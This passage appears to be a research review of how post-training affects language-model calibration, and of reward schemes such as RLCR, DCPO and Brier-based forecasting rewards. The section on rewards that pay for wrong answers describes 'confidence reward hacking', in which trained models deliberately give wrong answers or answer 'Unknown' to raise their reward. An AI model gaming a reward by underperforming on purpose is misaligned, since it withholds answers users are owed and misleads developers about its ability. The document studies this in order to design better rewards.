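Under the theory, a model should be calibrated if it was trained with the log loss and can predict its distribution of answers from the question alone. A base model should meet both conditions on short factual questions. It should fail the second on hard mathematics problems that it solves step by step, because it can't predict the final answer before working through the steps. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but doesn't rule it out.

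The questions also have to resemble the training text, because the theory is about matching that text. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, where a model's sampled answers may agree on a popular myth.

### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question they drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1. They prompted the models to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, a chain of thought (written reasoning that leads to an answer).

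Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models weren't better calibrated. A model that knows little can still be well calibrated if its samples disagree on the questions it usually gets wrong.

The researchers also checked the proposed mechanism. They added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to predict, directly from a GSM8K question, the distribution of answers that the original model would give. The original model tended to be well calibrated where this distribution was easy to learn and less so where it was hard, which was the case for chains of thought and the smallest model's full-sentence answers. This fits the theory well, although it rests on 15 data points from one model family and one dataset.

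Chain of thought made base models underconfident in mathematics. For example, 30 of 50 attempts might reach the right answer while the other 20 scatter over many wrong ones. The confidence is then 60%, but the most common answer is almost always right. This counts as a failure only if people use the most common answer, because a single attempt does have a 60% chance of being right.

Post-trained models using chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder problems. Post-training therefore isn't the only cause of miscalibration, and it doesn't always make models overconfident.

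### Why rewards make samples agree too much

Many of the post-trained models in these tests were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. To see which stage mattered, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a model from 2023. The base model and a version with only SFT were fairly well calibrated, but a version with SFT and DPO was much worse. The theory predicts this, since the log loss used in pretraining and SFT is proper and the DPO loss isn't.

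A small calculation shows why rewarding correct answers would have this effect. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, but answer A is right for 60% of such questions and answer B for 40%. If the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always gives A, it is right 60% of the time. Reward training therefore favours always giving A, which makes all 50 samples agree. The measured confidence is then 100%, while the accuracy is 60%.

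The second policy is better for someone who wants correct answers. But it makes agreement among samples useless for estimating how likely an answer is to be true, because the probabilities now reflect which answer earns more reward. The network may still contain the 60% estimate, but a user would need another way to get it, such as a confidence number that developers separately train the model to state.

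### Confident errors on factual questions

In a larger and more recent comparison, *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual questions (12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA). Each model wrote its most likely answer, and they measured its confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, base | Same, post-trained |
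|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

Calibration got worse in all five pairs, and highly confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real mistakes, so problems with automatic marking don't explain the increase.

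The exact figures are less reliable. In a separate breakdown in the same study, Qwen3 8B has an ECE of 0.268 on PopQA and 0.215 on TriviaQA after post-training. The ECE for the combined questions can't be higher than both, yet it is 0.400 in the main results. The two sets of results also conflict on accuracy, which falls after post-training in every pair in the main results but rises in every pair in the breakdown.

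In the main results, Mistral Nemo's accuracy drops from 57.7% to 47.6%. If those figures are right, up to 0.10 of the 0.25 rise in its ECE could come from worse answers rather than greater confidence. If its accuracy rose instead, greater confidence must explain the whole increase. Both sets of results show ECE rising after post-training for every pair they share, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. Mistral Nemo, which had the largest proportional increase, isn't in the breakdown.

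Huang and colleagues also followed Tulu 3, the assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, through its training stages. Its answers stayed about three tokens long, so answer length can't explain the changes. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers.

| Stage | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence | All answers with at least 95% confidence | Share of those that were wrong |
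|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 7% | 4% |
| After SFT | 258 | 14% | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 24% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 852 | 28% | 13% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of these answers. The base model meets that standard, but the final model is wrong on more than 10%. The final model made almost 14 times as many confident errors because it gave about four times as many highly confident answers, and each was about three times as likely to be wrong. RLVR mostly increased the number of confident answers and hardly changed how often they were wrong.

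SFT doubled the error rate among confident answers in one study but left Mistral 7B fairly well calibrated in another. Both findings can be true because SFT, although it uses a proper loss, fits the model to new example answers that may state facts the base model hasn't learned. The studies also measured confidence differently. Among the Mistral models, Huang and colleagues found only 13 highly confident errors after SFT, compared with 186 for the base model. The SFT model wrote longer sentences, in which uncertainty about ordinary words such as "The" or "official" lowers the average probability even when the words stating the fact have high probability. After DPO, there were 655 highly confident errors, even though the answers were longer still.

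Sampling more answers to the same question often didn't expose the errors. Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers for each highly confident error and found that post-trained models kept repeating the same false answer in 68% of cases. The entropy of the sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models, but 0.51, almost chance, for post-trained models. Liu found a similar problem on TruthfulQA.

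A low AUROC is harder to fix than overconfidence. If a model reported 95% whenever it should report 70%, and 80% whenever it should report 50%, its answers would still be in the right order, and a developer could correct the numbers with a lookup table. A lookup table can't separate right answers from wrong ones if both have the same confidence. These two AUROC figures are based on agreement among samples, though, and token probabilities or the network's internal state may still contain a usable signal.

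### Does preference training have a stopping point?

Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the DPO loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows, however large the gap already is. Even if the model has no information for choosing between two names, training can still lower the loss by making the preferred one more and more probable.

A single SFT example has the same property, because −log p keeps falling until p reaches 1. In both cases, disagreement in the data limits confidence. If 30% of otherwise similar comparisons favour the other answer, a very large gap increases the average DPO loss, so training settles on a finite gap. The loss therefore pushes towards certainty mainly when the model can memorise each comparison or when the comparisons consistently favour one kind of answer. Repeated training on the same comparisons makes memorising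 easier.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues with Mistral 7B fits this account. They ran DPO on the same data for ten passes, far more than in their normal training. ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The drop in accuracy can account for only about 0.05 of the 0.13 rise in ECE, so the rest must come from higher confidence.

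### How much comes from the chat format?

Chat templates complicate comparisons of calibration as well as variety. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the template's effect from that of training by testing the post-trained models with and without the template. They measured calibration on MMLU using the probabilities of the answer letters, for six pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

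The average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models with a plain prompt and 0.220 with the chat template. The template therefore accounted for about a sixth of the total increase. The increase varied widely between models. With the template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

The post-trained models were also more accurate, by almost five percentage points with the template, but their average Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.232. The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, so the loss in calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy.

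Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison by counting wrong answers with at least 95% confidence:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that the changed weights are responsible for most of the increase, but their counts don't support this. With a plain prompt, the post-trained models show about half of the full increase for Mistral, a third for Qwen and 15% for Llama. The rest appears only with the template. The plain prompts also differed, because those for the base models included two worked examples and those for the post-trained models included none.

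The two studies may report different effects of the template because they use different measures. If a template raises the confidence of a wrong answer from 94% to 96%, ECE barely changes, but the answer now counts as a highly confident error. The tasks also differ, since choosing a letter is not the same as writing a name. Both studies find that post-training harms calibration even without the template, and that the template usually makes calibration worse.

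The template's effect is less consistent when researchers ask the model to state its confidence. Adding the template lowered the ECE of stated percentages from 0.65 to 0.51 for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it from 0.21 to 0.41 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested which part of the chat format affects calibration. They showed post-trained models a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 percentage points on P(True), 18 on stated percentages and 27 on stated phrases. Calibration was also worse, and moving the answer to the user's turn is an easy way to recover some of it.

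The researchers call this an ownership bias, but they inserted the answers themselves, using all four options in turn, including the three wrong ones. The models may simply have learned that text in the assistant's turn is usually correct, since developers select the training answers for quality. That would be a sensible prediction about the training data, but it misleads users when the assistant is wrong.

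### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

RLVR rewards a correct final answer regardless of the model's confidence. Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B this way on mathematics problems, in its mode without extended reasoning, and tracked its confidence during training. They tested it on the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, with eight attempts at each.

The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The standard deviation of its confidence fell from about 8 percentage points to 3, so a user would see almost the same confidence for nearly every answer. To measure overconfidence, Ma and colleagues used a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, a smaller increase than that in average confidence, presumably because accuracy also improved.

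The starting model had already been post-trained and was badly overconfident, so the run shows what further reward training adds, not what RLVR does to a base model. It is also unclear what the 0.88 measures. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but for a 500-token solution to reach 0.88, the average token would need a probability above 0.999. The figure may cover only the final answer, or it may be an average over tokens.

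Ma and colleagues also argue that once a model is overconfident, the gradient that improves accuracy points partly against the one that improves calibration. That argument matters most for methods that reward both at once.

### Missing figures for the leading models

A plot in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that post-training with RLHF had made the model's calibration worse. The plot became a standard reference for the claim that post-training harms calibration, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

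Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Olmo 3. None reported calibration, although all gave results on dozens of other tests. The researchers describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. It doesn't cover models released later in 2026.

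Outside researchers lack access to the base models of closed assistants, so the direct evidence on how post-training affects calibration comes from open models. These have at most about 70 billion parameters, and most were released between 2023 and 2025. Developers of larger models could compare their own base and post-trained versions with little extra work, since answers on most multiple-choice, mathematics and coding tests are already marked right or wrong.

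## Can a model be trained both to be right and to know how likely it is to be right?

Ordinary post-training tends to harm calibration, and the RLVR reward does nothing to prevent this. Since 2025, several groups have added a score for confidence to the reward. They generally report better calibration but disagree about whether the added score reduces accuracy.

### Why a reward for correct answers favours guessing

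Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 10% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, giving that answer scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. To maximize its score, the model should therefore always guess. This scoring also doesn't reward the model for saying that it is guessing, since an answer labelled "10% sure" scores the same as the same answer labelled "99% sure".

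Developers can discourage guessing by penalizing wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a scheme in which a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where the developer chooses the threshold t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3, and an answer with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is above 0.75, so the model should abstain when it is less sure than that. A user who gets an answer then learns that the model's confidence passed the threshold, but not by how much.

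### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to write a confidence q, between 0 and 1, after each answer. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its reward is

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

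p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right and lowers the reward otherwise. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, stating 0.5 earns 0.45, and stating 1 earns 0.40. A model that states its true chance earns p² on average, which grows with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Deliberately answering wrong can't raise the reward, because a wrong answer never earns more than 0.

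Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the threshold scheme over many thresholds always gives a reward that favors both honesty and accuracy. RLCR is one such average, in which each threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), so low thresholds count for more than high ones.

Like ordinary RLVR, RLCR favours giving the same answer every time, so the model's uncertainty would appear only in the confidence it states. RLCR therefore doesn't restore the kind of calibration that base models have.

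### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can't simply replace the Brier score in this reward. A correct answer given with confidence q would earn 1 + log q, and a wrong one log(1 − q). A model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, earns log 1, which is 0. If it instead gives an answer with a 50% chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly, it earns 0.5 + log 0.5 on average, or about −0.19, so it does better by being wrong on purpose. According to Tan and colleagues, this remains true until the chance of being right reaches about 65%.

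Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and their analysis gives a simple test for it. If a proper reward gives at least as much for a right answer as for a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero, improving accuracy never lowers the expected reward. RLCR just passes, because both rewards are 0. Doubling the Brier term fails the test, because a right answer with zero confidence then gets −1 while a wrong one still gets 0. The model can then expect a higher reward from a deliberate mistake than from its best answer whenever that answer's chance of being right is below 50%.

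They then trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with different rewards. One dataset was based on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that come with source texts. They removed two of each question's sources at random, which made some questions much harder. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
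| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled Brier term removed about 16% of the correct answers to easy questions and 54% of those to hard ones. This fits the theory, since a deliberate mistake increases the expected reward only where the model is likely to fail anyway. Near the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These responses were honest, but the model had stopped trying questions it could have answered correctly 40% of the time.

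A flawed reward doesn't always cause this much damage. The doubled Brier term barely changed accuracy on one mathematics dataset, BigMath, but reduced it to almost zero on another, DeepMath-103K. Shrinking the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its size prevented the problem on every dataset tested.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, without a KL penalty. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each question, so the model had to notice when it lacked information. They also tested it on six other datasets covering factual questions, mathematics, science and common sense.

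| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RL with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and almost eliminated calibration error. It did slightly better than a second model that the researchers trained only to estimate the first model's confidence, and it takes less compute to run.

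Ordinary RL appears to have improved calibration on HotpotQA, where ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, and harmed it elsewhere, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. After ordinary RL, the ECE equals the share of wrong answers in both columns, and confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, as expected if the model states nearly 100% confidence every time. Both results are explained by this rise in confidence from the base model's level, which was already around 93%, judging by its accuracy and ECE. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, which closed part of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it hardly changed on the other tests, so the extra confidence widened the gap there.

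RLCR models write a short analysis of their uncertainty before giving a numerical confidence, but most of the improvement comes from the reward. Prompting the ordinary RL model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Having the RLCR model skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its responses from 249 tokens to 113.

The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar tasks. ECE there was still 0.21, which means the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. On some of these tasks, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 100%. In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary RL (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A brief round of SFT before RLCR lowered ECE further, to 0.08, but cut accuracy outside mathematics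 from 50.9% to 43.8%.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME, RLCR reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.515 to 0.224, but its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary GRPO. On MATH-500, an easier set, RLCR had no such loss. It scored 90.2%, while the GRPO model scored 88.0% when it also had to state its confidence and 90.4% when it didn't. The AIME gap is only about two problems, but RLCR also lost accuracy on a coding test, LiveCodeBench v5, where it solved 26.7% of the tasks and GRPO solved 32.0%.

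Ma and colleagues explain the drop in accuracy as a conflict between gradients, which are the directions in which a small change to the weights most improves each objective. In their proof, they assume that the model is overconfident, that its right answers tend to carry more confidence than its wrong ones, and that each answer's confidence is fixed. The model can then lower its average confidence only by giving confident answers less often. Those answers are more often right, so accuracy falls.

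The proof leaves out part of the calibration gradient. Calibration error depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy, and training changes both, but the proof treats accuracy as fixed. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 92% in its right answers and 87% in its wrong ones. Its overall average confidence is 90%, which is 30 points too high. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong answers to right ones raises accuracy by one point but average confidence by only 0.05 points, so the model becomes less overconfident. If the error is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, including the missing part removes the conflict for every overconfident model. This error measure meets the conditions of the proof.

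The assumption about confidence also doesn't fit RLCR well. It fits token probabilities, which the model assigns to the answer itself, but a model that writes its confidence as a number can change "90%" to "60%" without changing its answer. The RLCR reward formula shows that, in principle, one policy can be both the most accurate and the best calibrated.

### Sharing one reward between answers and confidence

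Training can still have trouble reaching that policy, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same weight. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem and all of them are wrong. Seven state a confidence of 0.9 and receive a reward of −0.81, and one states 0.1 and receives −0.01. GRPO gives every token in the last attempt a weight of about +2.65, which makes both its sensible confidence and its faulty reasoning more likely. Under ordinary RLVR, the model would have learned nothing from this group. If attempts that give up early also tend to state low confidence, the model could learn to give up early. The problem should be worst on hard questions, where groups contain many wrong answers.

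Ma and colleagues propose a fix, DCPO, that trains the two parts of a response separately. The weight on the reasoning and answer depends only on correctness, and the weight on the confidence tokens depends only on how close the stated confidence is to a target. The target is the average of that attempt's result (1 or 0) and the share of the group's attempts that succeeded. In the example, the faulty reasoning would get a weight of zero, while the low confidence would still become more likely.

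DCPO reached 41.6% accuracy on the AIME, with an ECE of 0.188. Its average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 60.8%, compared with 56.5% for RLCR and 60.4% for GRPO without stated confidence. When Ma and colleagues removed only the separation, average accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. This is good evidence that sharing one signal caused much of the loss in their runs.

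Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward, which is based on the absolute distance from the target, isn't a proper scoring rule. If six of eight attempts are right, the targets are 0.875 for the right ones and 0.375 for the wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish them should report 0.75, which is 0.19 from the target on average, but reporting 0.875 reduces the average distance to 0.125. DCPO therefore rewards some overconfidence on questions the model usually gets right, although it worked well in practice.

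Later experiments showed that accuracy doesn't have to fall, even without separation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports runs with the same model, Qwen3 8B, and the same collection of training problems, but a different variant of GRPO. Average accuracy on eight mathematics tests was 64.2% with ordinary RL, 65.3% with RLCR and 64.7% with DCPO.

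The loss of accuracy also depends on the starting model. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared RLCR with ordinary RL on six mathematics tests. RLCR lost 0.6 points of accuracy with Qwen3 8B, 2.0 with Qwen2.5 7B and 7.4 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The paper's own method has the model state one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. It penalises a gap between the two when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered 4.6 of the 7.4 points with the Llama model and 1.7 of the 2.0 with Qwen2.5, while still using a single reward for the whole response. However, the extra penalties make the reward improper. With both penalty weights set to 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best to state 58%.

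Another possible cause of lost accuracy is that RLCR rewards progress on hard questions only weakly. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% increases the ordinary reward by 0.05, but it increases p² by less than 0.01. Raising it from 90% to 95% increases p² by 0.09. GRPO partly offsets this when it rescales rewards within each group. Tan and colleagues, who didn't rescale, tested another provably safe reward that is about half as large as RLCR's when p is small. On the easy part of DeepMath-103K, accuracy was 33% with this reward, 51% with RLCR and 53% with a correctness-only reward, so a reward can have the right optimum and still train a model slowly.

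The conflict between accuracy and calibration doesn't seem fundamental. The same policy can maximise both, and some RLCR runs lost no accuracy. Where accuracy did fall, separating the signals recovered most of the loss. A model with limited capacity might still have to trade a little of one for the other, but these experiments don't isolate that effect.

### Models that start out too confident

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined three models, including Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B, before this kind of training. Each stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, and the bias towards high numbers was the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

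Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on a certain kind of question but nearly always states 95%. The average Brier score is 0.63 for stating 95% and 0.21 for stating 30%, so stating 30% is better by 0.42. But training pushes rare outputs less than common ones, so if the model writes "30%" once in a thousand responses, the push towards it is 0.42 × 0.001, or about 0.0004.

In the study's RLCR run, expected calibration error (ECE) fell during training, but the model didn't get better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It shifted probability among a few high confidence values until their average matched its average accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower.

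The study's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers drew 50 responses to each question from the starting model and replaced the confidence in each response with a target halfway between that response's result and the question's success rate, as in DCPO. Since 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, they selected equal numbers of responses for each target value. They trained the model on the confidence in all the selected responses, but on the reasoning only in the correct ones, so it wouldn't learn to copy mistakes.

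Starting from CalibSFT lowered RLCR's average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases. It also improved the calibration of four other training methods, including DCPO. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes reading the confidence from the network through a differentiable calculation instead of sampling it as text. In principle, training could then move the confidence directly towards a better value, even one that the model would almost never write.

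### Forecasting real events

A reward based only on the Brier score fails in question answering because the model can choose an answer that is sure to be wrong, give it a probability of zero, and get a perfect score. In forecasting, someone else chooses the event, so a model asked for the probability of an interest rate rise next month can raise its expected score only by giving a better probability. Prediction is then the goal itself, and a proper scoring rule can serve as the whole reward.

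*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied this idea to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model gave a probability for an event, and its reward was the negative of the Brier score. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with such a reward matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. The survey treats this as suggestive but not conclusive evidence that a good reward can partly make up for a model's smaller size.

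Each event happens only once, which makes the reward noisy. If a model correctly puts an event at 30% and it happens, training favours attempts that gave it a higher probability, along with the reasoning behind them. The survey warns that this can teach models to rationalise outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement in Brier score from training on outcomes at 5–10%, but warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after long training. One likely reason is that the model memorises outcomes when it sees the same events repeatedly.

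The training algorithm can cause the same drift. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trace it to the step in which GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of their group. They trained Qwen3 4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using real experimental results and a logarithmic reward. With standard GRPO, the ECE was 0.29. Without the division, it was 0.04. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% and 68%.

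For example, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half of a group's forecasts are 70% and half are 90%. The two are almost equally good, with 70% slightly ahead. The 90% forecasts score slightly higher when the event happens and much lower when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, so the 90% forecasts get a weight of +1 four times out of five and −1 the rest of the time. Their average weight is +0.6, so training moves towards 90% and then beyond it, even though the reward is proper and its expected value is highest at 80%.

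In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left out the division when they trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open 106-billion-parameter model, to do its own research for forecasts. On several dates before each event, the model searched an archive of news articles published by that date, read some of them and gave a probability for every possible outcome. The training set contained 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market. All the forecast dates were after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes during pretraining.

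They tested the model on events from March to May 2026. On one set, Forecast-Dojo, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so giving each outcome the same probability scores 0.771, only slightly worse than the original model's score. On the other set, FutureX, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.9%, and the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

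To find the source of the improvement, Ye and colleagues swapped the evidence that different versions of the model had collected. Training had made the model better at both finding useful articles and turning them into probabilities. When they restored the division by the standard deviation, the probabilities got worse, but the model's top-ranked outcome was right about as often as before.

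## Does training on rewards add abilities or narrow them?

Researchers make three claims about how reward training affects what a model can do. Some say it lowers scores on tasks unrelated to the reward, an effect called the alignment tax. Others say it makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, but doesn't let it solve any new ones. Others say it teaches new skills. A single model could show all three effects on different tasks, so evidence for one claim doesn't refute the others.

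### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT made it worse on some standard benchmarks. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this loss, known as the alignment tax, as the model's score on general tests before alignment minus its score afterwards, so the tax is negative if the model improves. Results for newer models are mixed.

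Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | +1.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | −1.6 |
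| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | −0.5 |

The average change is almost exactly zero. Post-training also had mixed effects on Llama 3.1 8B, raising its accuracy on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 46.5% to 50.7% but lowering it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 31.5% to 29.1%. These comparisons use finished assistants, so they don't separate the effect of reward training from that of SFT.

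*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. It describes a small component, added to the model and trained on a reward for helpful, honest and harmless answers, whose strength the user can adjust. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 improved the TruthfulQA scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by 7 and 5 points, probably because the reward favours honesty. But accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 57.0% to 54.7% for Llama and from 82.2% to 65.5% for Qwen. The paper calls the loss of reasoning ability slight, which fits Llama but not Qwen, whose share of failed problems nearly doubled.

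Training on a narrow task can also hurt performance on closely related problems. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical generalisation, trained models with reinforcement learning on one kind of problem and tested them on variants that needed a different strategy. The base model was unusually good at such variants of a matrix problem, but it lost this strength after training. The alignment tax therefore depends on what the reward favours and which tests researchers choose, and current models don't show a general decline.

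### Many attempts at the same problem

The best-known evidence that reward training does not enable models to solve new problems comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In mathematics, they started with base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, so SFT played no part. They gave both versions the same prompt, without worked examples, sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, and compared pass@k from one attempt to several hundred or more.

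The RLVR models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k increased. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RLVR version at k = 128.

An example with two tasks shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves an easy task in 50% of attempts and a hard one in 5%. After RLVR, it solves the easy task in 90% of attempts and never solves the hard one. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success in each attempt.

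| k | Base model, easy task | Base model, hard task | Base model, average pass@k | RLVR model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 45% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 51% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 99.7% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the RLVR model at k = 3 because it still sometimes solves the hard task.

Yue and colleagues also followed a single training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. A model can get worse at hard problems partly because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same weights and can make the rare correct solution even less likely, because the reward does nothing to preserve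 it.

Three further results support the view that RLVR mostly redistributes probability. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the RLVR model solved. The base model also gave the RLVR model's solutions high probabilities, similar to those of its own most likely solutions, although this test covered only two problems. When Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, its pass@k was still lower than the base model's, so reduced randomness doesn't fully explain the narrowing.

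A weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) didn't help either. Pass@1 was about the same as without it, but pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising because the penalty should in theory help preserve variety, though it is only one comparison.

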